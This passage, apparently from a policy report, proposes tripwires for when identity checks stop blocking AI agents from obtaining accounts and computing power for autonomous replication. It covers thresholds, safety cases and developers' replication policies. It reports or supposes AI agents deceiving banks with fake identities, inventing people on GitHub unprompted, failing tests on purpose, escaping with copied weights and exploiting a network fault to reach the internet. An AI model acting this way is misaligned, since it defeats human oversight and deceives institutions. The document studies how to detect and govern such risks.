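*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends a more rigorous method for misuse risks, working back from expected harm to a capability threshold. It also separates inputs backed by outside evidence from guesses. Here, the memory of a chip and the election price changes have outside evidence, while the 10 percent success rate and the limit of twice the usual price are judgements. Deriving those two figures from expected harm would require an estimate of how often an agent with an account would replicate and cause damage, which nobody has measured.

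### How the two levels compare with existing schemes

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes a similar pair of levels. Its "red lines" mark dangers that could lead to irreversible catastrophe, including autonomous replication and power-seeking, and its "yellow line" is an early warning that a system is getting close to them. A model would need only basic testing until it crossed the yellow line, and stricter safety measures after that.

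The laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, built these ideas into a risk management framework in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that a model approaching a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work proceeds. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on development or release.

Both levels proposed here would come before the red line for replication, because an agent that has opened a bank account has not yet copied itself. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports acting that early, since it accepts self-replication as a possible red line but argues that the threshold should be set several levels earlier. But the yellow zone is too broad to replace a specific sign. In July 2025, Liu and colleagues placed several reasoning models in the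 yellow zone for self-replication, and that rating doesn't show whether the models could open an account.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has "alert thresholds" below its "Critical Capability Levels", the levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. An alert threshold is meant to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The right gap between the two therefore depends on how often evaluators test and how quickly models improve. The same reasoning gives a formula for the liveness check:

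lower level = higher level ÷ 2^(time between tests ÷ doubling time)

If success rates double every three months and evaluators test every three months, the lower level is half the higher one, or 5 percent. If they test every six months, the lower level falls to 2.5 percent, which is hard to measure with 60 attempts. This is the main reason for testing every three months.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, consults experts and prepares a response plan. The plan may include moving the alert threshold if Google judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. None of the framework's capability levels concerns obtaining money, computing power or accounts. The nearest is a lower "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when Google can no longer rule out that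 it would significantly undermine human control.

Many companies' thresholds have no numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy at the time a score of only 25 percent for defining its thresholds quantitatively, and argued that thresholds should match the tests a company actually runs. But precise thresholds can also mislead. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant warned that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the broader danger. For example, an agent could pass six liveness checks in 60 and still be unable to keep a server running, so crossing that threshold can show that one assumption has weakened but can't measure the whole risk of replication.

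### How many signs should trigger a response?

Suppose each of the four signs has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the false alarms are independent. The chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 0.34

If the response requires two signs, the chance falls to about 5 percent:

1 − 0.9^4 − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9^3 ≈ 0.05

A rule that needs only one sign would have about an 88 percent chance of causing at least one false alarm over five years, compared with about 24 percent for a rule that needs two. Developers would probably stop taking the first rule seriously. But the second rule would miss more real failures. If identity checks had failed and each sign had a 60 percent chance of showing it that year, at least one sign would appear 97 percent of the time and at least two 82 percent of the time.

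The two-sign rule also works badly when some of the signs aren't measured. If evaluators could read only the record of account openings, the rule could never trigger a response, even after a bank had confirmed an unbacked account. And counting the signs treats all four as evidence about the same claim, although anonymous chip rental doesn't weaken a bank's check.

A better rule would work as follows:

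- Any sign at its lower level calls for a closer look.
- A confirmed unbacked opening at the higher level triggers the response by itself.
- Six liveness passes trigger it if a separate team repeats the result or if account prices also reach their higher level.
- The purchase of eight chips triggers it if a separate team can repeat the purchase. The response would then concern the assumption that an agent needs to pass an identity check to get computing power.

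A fall in prices would never trigger the response alone, because it could have too many other causes. If strict confirmation reduces false alarms about account openings to 2 percent a year, and every other sign or repeat test has an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm, this rule would give a false alarm in about 5 percent of years. That is about the same as the simple two-sign rule, but this rule would still work without a price index.

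These calculations are invalid when signs share a cause. Suppose an assessor initially puts a 20 percent probability on identity checks stopping fewer than half of attempts. An evaluator then reports agents passing liveness checks, and a bank reports a false account. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the combined ratio is 16 and the probability rises to 80 percent.

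But if both used the same face-generation tool against the same vendor's product, the bank's report may add little evidence. The correct calculation multiplies the ratio for the first observation by the ratio for the second *given the first*. Suppose the evaluator has already shown that the tool works on this product, and the bank's report then has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.75 if it is false. The second ratio is then 1.2, the combined ratio is 4.8, and the estimate rises only from 50 percent to about 55 percent. If the two reports describe the same event, the second ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 50 percent.

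Correlation between signs also weakens the two-sign rule. If two of the four signs always give false alarms together, the rule's chance of a false alarm rises from 5 percent to about 11 percent a year. To detect correlated signs, evaluators can record the tool, vendor, testing team and original source behind each reading. Signs that share any of these should count as one until someone shows that they provide separate evidence.

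News coverage creates the same problem. Miami Herald's *Meow now lets AI agents open a business account and move money* reports that an agent can complete know-your-customer checks, but attributes this to Meow, so it adds no evidence beyond the company's own claim. da Costa's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, about a reported first by an agent called Manfred, describes "banking relationships", but opening a crypto wallet doesn't require a bank.

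Better methods for combining warning signs are only starting to appear. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that most existing measurements cover isolated failures. It divides loss-of-control risk into misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and evasion of monitoring, with 13 measurable aspects. Capability alone could not explain the differences in risk among the 13 leading models it tested. The four tripwires here cover only what agents can do and buy, so even if all four reached their higher levels, an assessor would still need separate evidence about whether an agent would try to replicate.

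### Who declares that a threshold has been crossed?

Under Google's framework, an internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new section on governance "thin" and says that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. A developer knows its model best, but it may have to delay a product if it declares that the model has crossed a threshold. A bank knows whether it accepted a false applicant, but admitting this could damage its reputation. An evaluator has less commercial interest, but it may also have to explain its own actions, since the confirmed GitHub accounts came from an evaluator's test.

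One solution is to separate measuring a sign from reviewing the result. An evaluator would publish each reading, and a crossing would take effect automatically if the reading reached the threshold. The crossing would stand unless an outside panel overturned it within 60 days on grounds listed in advance, such as a test against the wrong version of a product or an account that had a consenting owner. Banks could show the panel their records in confidence, which might make them more willing to report near misses.

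The 60-day review matches the two months assumed earlier for confirming a result. If success rates doubled every three months, a rate of 10 percent would reach about 16 percent in that time, so any precautions from the closer look should continue during the review. Automatic rules can be crude. A former researcher at a leading laboratory, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The panel would correct obvious mistakes, but a developer could not avoid the response by failing to reach a decision.

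Someone must also be responsible for taking the readings. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, listed no new replication results on its blog between late December 2025 and late October 2026. An assessor could treat a missed reading as a reason to look more closely. Under that rule, three of the four signs would need a closer look now.

### Resetting a tripwire

If a vendor fixes a weakness, the tripwire should eventually reset, or providers would get no credit for improving. But one good result shouldn't be enough to reset it, because an agent whose success rate is still 10 percent could easily pass five checks in 60 instead of six, and the tripwire would switch on and off by chance.

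For the liveness check, a reasonable reset rule is no more than one pass in 120 attempts across two consecutive quarterly tests. An agent with a 5 percent success rate would meet the rule less than 2 percent of the time, while one with a 1 percent rate would meet it about two thirds of the time. Evaluators would need to use the strongest agent available at the time of the reset, with at least as much computing power and development work as before. Otherwise, the apparent recovery might come from a weaker test.

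A tripwire set off by a confirmed account opening should not reset just because a year passes without another being reported, since banks might have failed to notice others. It could reset once the provider has changed its check, evaluators have failed to repeat the opening under the liveness rule, and other large providers have confirmed that they don't have the same weakness. For the price tripwire to reset, prices would have to stay above the lower threshold for six months, measured against the average from before the fall. If the average came from the most recent year, a permanently low price would eventually look normal.

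The tripwire for computing power would reset only if evaluators searched the remaining sellers and failed, in two consecutive tests, to obtain even two H100s for a month. One seller starting to ask for identification would not be enough, because customers may have moved to another seller.

Resetting a tripwire can't undo an earlier decision to release a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that developers cannot withdraw published weights, and recommends a larger safety margin for such models. It doesn't list loss of control among the added risks, citing no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But a developer who relied on identity checks to justify an open release would need those checks to work for as long as people could run the model, so the checks' weakest period would matter more than the latest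 reading.

### Keeping thresholds fixed as agents' accounts become normal

Banks already struggle to tell agents apart. Biometric Update's *Socure launches Agent Intelligence to verify who’s behind AI agents* reports that large US banks are finding agents inside customers' accounts, usually with the customer's permission and password. Morgan Stanley has started blocking them, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Biometric Update's *Banks prepare for AI agents, but consumers hesitate to hand over control* reports that in Europe, 95 percent of providers surveyed by Signicat plan to accept applications from authorised agents, and 83 percent expect these to bring in a meaningful share of new business within three years.

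Adoption may be slower than providers expect. At a Signicat event, the financial adviser Leda Glyptis recalled a large payments company's forecast that AI would start about a third of payments and carry out about a third of customer sign-ups by the end of 2026. According to Biometric Update, this didn't happen. Evaluators therefore have some time to establish a baseline before agents' accounts become common.

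As these accounts spread, an assessor might start to see unbacked ones as an acceptably small share of ordinary business. Suppose agents open 100 accounts in one year, one of them unbacked, and 100,000 accounts three years later, 20 of them unbacked. The unbacked share falls from 1 percent to 0.02 percent, but the number of unbacked accounts grows twentyfold. The threshold should therefore be a number of confirmed unbacked accounts, not a share of all agents' accounts.

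Investigators also need a consistent way to decide which accounts are unbacked. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* includes a question that could help: who can pause the agent, revoke its authority or put things right when it makes a mistake? For each suspicious account, an investigator could contact the named owner and ask whether they authorised the opening and can stop the agent. Evaluators should separately count cases where the owner authorised the opening but has since lost control of the agent.

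Comparisons between developers can also weaken a threshold. Google's framework allows the company to consider whether other public models have similar capabilities and weaker safeguards, since releasing one more may add little risk. This can be a fair argument about a single release, but if every developer applied it to identity checks, each new model that passed would seem to add almost no risk, even though the checks no longer stopped any of them. The tripwires should therefore measure whether the best available agent can pass, whichever company made it.

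Some numbers will still have to change. Eight H100s may become a poor measure once newer chips replace them or smaller models can do the same work. The threshold could instead be enough computing power to run the strongest publicly available model. When evaluators change a threshold or test, they could run both the old and new versions for two rounds and publish both sets of results, so that readers can tell whether a difference comes from the agents or from the new measurement.

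## What should change in a replication risk assessment once a tripwire fires?

When evidence crosses one of these thresholds, an assessor has to find and recheck every conclusion that relied on identity checks. This is much easier if the developer has written its reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear operators, airlines and railways already use safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) adapts the method to AI, with cyberattacks as the example.

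### How an inability argument is built

Goemans and colleagues chose an inability argument, which they define as an argument that a system cannot do something even without safeguards. They contrast it with arguments from control (existing safeguards would prevent the harm) and trustworthiness (the system could cause the harm but reliably wouldn't). They considered inability arguments the simplest and best understood of the three, and wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on them.

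The argument starts with a broad claim that nobody can test directly. The writer breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support. Because a test has to stand in for the real act, the writer adds side claims, such as that the test is realistic. The writer also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. The table applies this structure to replication, which the cyber template does not cover.

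| Part of the argument | Example for autonomous replication |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The model cannot replicate without human help |
| Narrower claim | It cannot get an account with which to rent computing power |
| Test that stands in for the act | It fails a commercial liveness check |
| Evidence | Records of 60 attempts |
| Side claims | The check is as strict as a bank's; the evaluators gave the agent good tools; it has no other way to get computing power |
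| Defeaters | A human stand-in takes the check; the agent fails on purpose; the provider weakens its check later |

An agent has to complete every step to replicate, so one step that it reliably fails is enough to support the main claim. But it needs only one route through each step, so the claim that it cannot get computing power is false if any route is open. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest ways of causing harm, because a model that fails at those is unlikely to manage harder ones. The easiest way to get computing power may not involve an identity check.

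Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, calls a skill "precursory" if a model could not reach a more dangerous capability without it. Passing an identity check fits this description only while an agent has no other way to acquire money, computing power and accounts.

Identity checks also don't fit well in an inability argument, because the developer doesn't run them. If a bank switches to a cheaper vendor, a model may be able to open an account that it couldn't open before, even though its weights haven't changed. A developer who relies on the check is making a control argument that depends on safeguards at thousands of other companies. The developer should state this in the safety case, so that readers know to ask whether those safeguards still work.

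Published risk assessments differ in how much they depend on this step. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 considered whether the model could copy its weights to an outside server and support itself there. Anthropic rated three protections as moderate: its internal monitoring, the model's apparent lack of any goal of escaping, and the limited harm an escaped copy could do. It rated two as weak: extra security around the weights, and the model's limited ability to fund itself. Anthropic thought there was a substantial chance that an escaped copy would shut down because of technical errors or lack of money.

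Anthropic doesn't mention identity checks in that passage, but they are one reason an escaped copy might struggle to cover its costs. If the checks failed, Anthropic would lose part of a protection it already considered weak, and its conclusion might barely change. But a developer that had argued that an escaped copy could never rent a server would have to redo its assessment from the start.

### What a failed check does to the estimate

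The effect is easiest to see in a worked example. The numbers below are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the steps are independent.

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Obtain enough money | 0.6 |
| Copy the weights out of the developer's systems | 0.2 |
| Pass an identity check to rent computing power | 0.1 |
| Install a working copy on the new machines | 0.5 |
| Keep it running for three months | 0.3 |

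Without the identity step, the chance of completing the chain is:

0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.018

With a working identity check, the chance is 0.018 × 0.1 = 0.0018, or about 1 in 560. If the check no longer stops the agent, the chance rises tenfold, to about 1 in 56.

That result assumes that the agent has no other way to get computing power. Suppose it could also buy or steal what it needs without an identity check, and that this works half the time. Its chance of getting computing power before the check failed was then 1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55 rather than 0.1, which makes the total 0.0099. When the identity check fails, the total still rises to 0.018, but only by a factor of about 1.8.

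| Chance that a route without an identity check works | Total while the check works | Total after it fails | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0018 | 0.018 | 10 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0034 | 0.018 | 5.3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.018 | 1.8 times |
| 0.8 | 0.0148 | 0.018 | 1.2 times |

A tripwire on identity checks therefore matters most where the other routes are closed. In the last row, the increase is small only because the risk was already high, so an assessor should not be reassured by it.

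Suppose that the bank route and the anonymous route each work 10 percent of the time, and then one of them improves to 90 percent. The total risk rises from 0.0034 to 0.0164, almost five times. If the other route later improves to 90 percent too, the total rises only to 0.0178. The first improvement accounts for most of the increase, so a developer who waits for a second sign will respond after nearly all of it has happened.

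The 0.1 also has to cover all the attempts an agent could make, not just one. If it could make 20 independent attempts, a 0.1 chance of at least one success would mean that each attempt succeeds only about 0.5 percent of the time. At the higher threshold for liveness checks, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is about 88 percent, which would already raise the example's total to nearly 0.016. Providers' other checks would make the true rise smaller, but the step can lose most of its protective value even while the check still stops the great majority of attempts.

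### When the steps are not independent

An agent that is good at one step is probably good at the others. Suppose one agent in ten is strong. It always passes the identity check, and it completes the other four steps 9 percent of the time. The other nine agents never pass the check, and they complete the other steps 1 percent of the time. The averages are still 0.1 for the identity step and 0.018 for the rest, but the chance of completing the whole chain is 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009, five times the earlier figure of 0.0018.

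If the check then stops working for all agents, the total only doubles, to 0.018. The check had halved the risk rather than cutting it tenfold, because it mostly stopped agents that would have failed anyway. An assessor who multiplies average scores can therefore underestimate the original risk and overestimate how much the check reduced it. To avoid both errors, the assessor needs the probability that an agent completes each step *given* that it has completed the earlier ones.

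The sign may also be evidence about the later steps. An agent that starts to pass liveness checks might have better tools or plan more carefully, which would help it with those steps too. If each of the other four chances rose by a fifth, their product would roughly double, from 0.018 to 0.037. With the check also failing, the total would be about 21 times the original 0.0018. If the agent passed because of a weakness in one vendor's product, that would be no reason to raise the other figures.

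Some steps make later ones harder for the agent. Money it spends on failed applications is not available for servers, and a false account may attract investigators who then find the machines. In that case, an agent that deceived a bank would be less likely to run for three months than one that never dealt with a bank.

Goemans and colleagues would be wary of totals like these. They kept their own risk threshold qualitative because tying test results to a number would suggest a precision the field did not have, though they proposed assigning probabilities to each claim as a subject for later research. For now, the calculation is more useful for comparing situations than for deciding that 0.0018 is safe. It shows which assumption matters most and how much the result changes if that assumption fails.

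### Matching the change to the sign

Each sign undermines a different claim, so a developer can write down in advance what it would withdraw.

| Sign that triggers the response | Claim to withdraw | Claim that may still stand |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness passes that a separate team repeats | A remote face check would stop the agent | Other checks, such as a review by staff, would stop it |
| Liveness passes together with a fall in account prices | The agent could not afford a verified account | An in-person check would stop it |
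| Confirmed unbacked opening | Banks, exchanges and large cloud providers would refuse the agent | It could not open many accounts or keep them for long |
| Repeated purchase of eight chips without identification | The agent needs to pass an identity check to get computing power | It could not get hundreds of chips this way |

The claims in the last column need their own evidence, and a developer cannot keep them merely because nobody has disproved them. To fall back on staff reviews, for example, it would need a test that shows how many false applications the staff catch.

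The format of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 would suit a replication risk assessment. The report pairs each claim that its conclusion depends on with an example of something that would put the claim in doubt. One example is a new method that lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4.6 on tests of sabotage ability. An entry for identity checks would name the claim, the threshold and the person who has to act. According to its table of contents, Anthropic's later risk report on Claude Mythos Preview also has a section on observations that could change the assessment.

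**The assessment should stop counting the identity check as a barrier.** After a confirmed failure, the simplest rule is to set the agent's chance of passing the check to 1. This probably overstates what the agent can do, but nobody will know the true rate at first, and an agent can choose the provider with the weakest check. If the sign was an anonymous purchase of eight chips, the rule should apply only to operations that need about that much computing power. Once the tripwire has reset, the developer can count the check as a partial barrier again.

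**Evaluators should test agents with accounts and money already supplied.** In METR's 2023 tests, evaluators supplied accounts because agents often could not open them. Once agents can, a supplied account stands in for one the agent could have got by itself. In a closed environment, evaluators could give the agent a wallet, two or three cloud accounts and a budget in line with current prices, and record what it does with them. They could then close one account without warning to see how it reacts. A model that scored badly before because it never got past the sign-up page might do much better.

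**Evaluators should run the remaining steps end to end.** Separate scores do not show whether an agent can carry its work from one stage to the next. Goemans and colleagues list this among the defeaters in their template, because abilities can interact in ways that combined scores miss. In the example, an agent that starts with money, weights and an account has two steps left, with a combined chance of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If that figure were right, evaluators who ran the two steps together 20 times would expect about three successes, and would see seven or more only about 2 percent of the time. Seven or more successes would therefore suggest that the separate scores had understated the risk. Evaluators cannot run each test for three months, but they could compress account reviews, failed machines and unpaid bills into a few days.

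**Alert thresholds for later steps should be lowered.** If the total has risen tenfold and two later steps remain, dividing each threshold by the square root of ten, about 3.2, would offset the rise. A threshold of 60 percent would fall to about 19 percent. If the total has risen only 1.8 times, it would fall to about 44 percent. Some models will already score above the new threshold and should set off the alert at once, because their scores were acceptable only while the identity check worked.

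**The developer's argument now has to rest on other safeguards.** These are keeping the weights secure, cloud providers noticing a rogue agent, and people being able to shut copies down. To bring the total in the example back to 0.0018 through security alone, the developer would have to cut the chance of losing the weights from 0.2 to 0.02. Alternatively, it could halve that chance to 0.1 and cut the chance that a copy runs for three months from 0.3 to 0.06.

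These targets are demanding, and they require different evidence from an inability argument, which relies on tests that the model fails. The developer has to show that its safeguards succeed against an agent that is trying to get around them. For weight security, that means hiring people to try to steal the weights. To test detection, a developer could run harmless copies of a model at several cloud providers, with the consent of the providers' managers, and count how many the monitoring staff find.

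Developers also need to practice shutting copies down. Goemans and colleagues ask for an emergency protocol to take a system offline. That works for a model on the developer's own machines, but an escaped copy runs on someone else's. The developer would need contacts at cloud providers who can act at night, and at stablecoin issuers who can freeze a wallet. A drill could measure how many hours pass between the first report and the shutdown of the last test copy.

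### Models that are already in use

A failed identity check affects every model whose developer relied on it, including those released years earlier. METR's assessment of rogue deployments in early 2026 suits this problem better than a report on a single model, because METR assessed whole companies and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly. A developer should keep a list of the models it cleared partly because of identity checks. Without one, its staff would have to reread every old assessment in the limited time they had to respond.

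If customers reach a model through the developer's servers, the developer can still limit its tools, watch for attempts to open accounts, or withdraw the model. The developer should also test it again with current software, because an agent built on an old model may now do things it could not do at release.

Developers have fewer options with an open-weight model because they cannot recall it after release. Goemans and colleagues say a safety case for such a model may therefore need more foresight.

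In the example, the risk from such a model depends much more on the identity check. Nobody has to steal the weights, so the probability of that step is 1 instead of 0.2. The total probability is 0.009 while the check works and 0.09 after it fails. This is the same tenfold increase as before, but it adds about 8 percentage points instead of 1.6.

The developer can still stop distributing the model itself, tell cloud providers what the model looks like when it runs, and refuse to justify releasing a successor with the same argument. It can also test the most capable modified versions that other people have published, since an agent's operator would probably choose one of those over the original. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tools that trace harmful models and their actions after release, because prevention alone is not enough once weights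 are public, but it lists these tools as a research priority, so a developer cannot yet count on them.

Reassessments should start with open-weight models, even though less can be done about them. More people can download the model with each week of delay, and cloud providers and banks most need a warning when the developer cannot intervene.

### What the sign leaves unchanged

An agent that can pass an identity check may never try to. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the commonly discussed scenarios in which people lose control of AI require systems to have capabilities that would let them undermine human control, and to use those capabilities to do so. METR similarly divides its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Passing a liveness check is evidence about means, and a bank with a weak check provides an opportunity, but neither is evidence about motive.

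Assessors should therefore not change their estimate of whether a model would try to replicate. If the evaluators told the agent to open an account and overrode its refusals, its success shows only that it could open one. If assessors put the chance of an attempt at 1 percent, the totals in the first example become 0.000018 and 0.00018. The failed check still makes replication ten times as likely, but from a much lower starting point.

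Some signs are evidence of both capability and motive. When agents invented people on GitHub in July 2026, nobody had asked them to, so the episode was evidence of what they would do in that setting as well as what they could do. Assessors should record it under both headings, but give it less weight as evidence of motive because the test conditions were unusual.

A model's own inclination to replicate also matters less when a human wants it to replicate. Someone who has downloaded or stolen the model can tell it to do so, and can remove its training to refuse. A developer can argue that its model's good behaviour makes replication unlikely for copies under its own control, but that argument hardly applies to open-weight models.

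The two kinds of evidence can also change at different times. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). If an identity tripwire had fired in the same month, assessors would have needed to record the two changes separately, because merging them into one general judgement that risk had risen would make it hard to reverse either one later.

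### An automatic response or a review?

People who favour an automatic response point to incentives, because a rule that takes effect by itself does not depend on anyone's willingness to deliver bad news. One defeater Goemans and colleagues list is that developers face strong pressure against the most extreme measures, such as shutting a model down or withdrawing it from the market. Outside evaluators face pressure too. METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

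Speed is another reason, because a slow response can use up the lead time. But a quick review may not help. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment (whether its behaviour matched what the company intended) before letting it act as an agent more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use.

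The reason for a review, rather than an automatic rule, is the harm that mistakes can do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. An automatic rule cannot account for whether a vendor has already fixed the fault or a different safeguard makes the failure unimportant. If it forced a developer to withdraw a product because of a faulty test, the developer would probably abandon the rule.

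Most of these changes don't force that choice, because they cost little and are easy to undo. Karnofsky argues that cheap, quick protections don't need an if-then commitment, since a developer can adopt them as soon as a risk seems somewhat plausible. Recalculating an estimate takes an afternoon, while withdrawing a popular model could cost a great deal and break other companies' products. It makes sense to start the cheap changes automatically and to require a review, with a deadline, before the expensive ones.

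The deadlines below are proposals. They run from the day when the evaluator publishes a reading that triggers the response.

| Change | Owner | Deadline | How it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the identity step to 1 and recalculate | Developer's head of risk assessment | 7 days | Automatically |
| List the released models that relied on the step | Developer's head of risk assessment | 14 days | Automatically |
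| Warn cloud providers about open-weight models on the list | Developer's head of security | 21 days | Automatically |
| Lower the alert thresholds for later steps | Developer's risk committee | 30 days | Automatically |
| Test with accounts and money supplied | Outside evaluator | 60 days | Automatically |
| Reassess open-weight models | Head of risk assessment, with an outside check | 90 days | Automatically |
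| Run the remaining steps end to end | Outside evaluator | 120 days | Automatically |
| Reassess models on the developer's own servers | Head of risk assessment, with an outside check | 120 days | Automatically |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | Chief executive | 30 days after its reassessment | After a review |
| Publish a new argument based on security, detection and shutdown | Chief executive | 180 days | After a review |

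From the day the tripwire fired, the developer could not use the identity step to justify a new release. If the outside panel overturned the tripwire reading within its 60 days, the developer could restore the old estimate and thresholds. By then it would have used some staff time and paid for one round of tests that would be useful anyway.

Each change has one owner, because a committee can let a deadline pass without anyone being at fault. The power to order a review also doesn't ensure that one happens. According to the commentator thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, may ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not done so for the August 2026 report. Each deadline should therefore have a default action that takes effect if no one decides in time. For example, if the chief executive has not decided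 within 30 days whether to restrict a model, the developer could switch off the model's ability to act as an agent until there is a decision.

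## Would evaluators and developers carry out the changes they committed to?

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI both treated autonomous replication as a danger that would require them to strengthen safeguards or stop development. By mid-2026, neither company's main safety policy had a threshold for autonomous replication. No developer appears to have promised to act if identity checks stop blocking AI agents, so this history is some of the best evidence of what might happen to such a promise.

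### How the replication thresholds disappeared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed model autonomy as one of four tracked risk categories. A model could reach the "medium" level by acquiring resources, for example by starting a rented Amazon server or completing a paid task on the freelance site Fiverr. It reached "critical" if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction. OpenAI promised not to develop a model further if its risk was still critical after safeguards. The company could release models at the medium level, so an agent that opened an account and rented a server would not have triggered any restriction.

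OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved replication to a list of "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting levels that trigger safeguards. Its definition of replication still includes acquiring resources, but the only response the framework lists is to make replication a tracked category again. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can describe a plausible route to severe harm and measure the relevant capability. The harm must also be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that its account of how replication would cause such harm was not yet mature enough to meet this standard.

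Critics disagreed about the change. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the research categories, but thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a developer can't rely on defending only against dangers it can describe in detail, especially when it comes to autonomous replication.

Anthropic's 2023 policy made replication a trigger for stronger safeguards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a later Anthropic test report that set a warning level of 50 percent aggregate success on five tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so a model with a 7 percent chance of success per attempt would have had about an even chance of passing each task. Such a low bar suits an early warning, but reaching it wouldn't show that a model can replicate.

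In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and later decided that replication at the level it first considered did not require the stronger safeguards. In the same revision, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and extended the maximum gap between full assessments from three months to six. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticized the new policy for mentioning replication only in a parenthetical note and for no longer covering "containment", which had included preventing a model from copying itself out.

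| Policy | Status of autonomous replication | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Threshold | Stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Critical level of a tracked category | No further development unless safeguards lower the risk |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Checkpoint | More testing and faster preparation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Research category | Possible return to the tracked categories |
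| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold | None specific to replication |

Anthropic's July 2026 thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None mentions replication, resource acquisition or identity checks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules, lists the ability to "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures" as an example of the highest of three tiers for loss of control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and none of them mentions identity checks.

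### What developers did under pressure

Developers have sometimes acted before they were sure a threshold had been reached. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, although it had not established that the model needed them. That month, it also narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that biological misuse was more likely to come from users who got around the model's safeguards than from an employee who stole the weights.

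OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for its upcoming model Astra. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, following the approach it had taken to biology in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

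OpenAI had already interrupted some training after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run, and its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI took on some of these burdens before it had classified Astra as Critical.

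A second stoppage followed in September, after a model in training exploited a network fault to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

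Both stoppages followed incidents, not test scores that crossed a threshold. This suggests that a developer would respond more readily to a bank confirming an unbacked account than to an agent passing six of 60 liveness checks. Waiting for the bank's confirmation would lose the early warning that the liveness test could provide.

The Astra case also shows that a company can follow a promise's wording without its main restriction visibly taking effect. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, both classified the model as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. Smaller-scale training had continued in August, and the large run had restarted on 28 August. OpenAI may have been right about the safeguards, but it decided both when the duty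 to halt began and when it ended.

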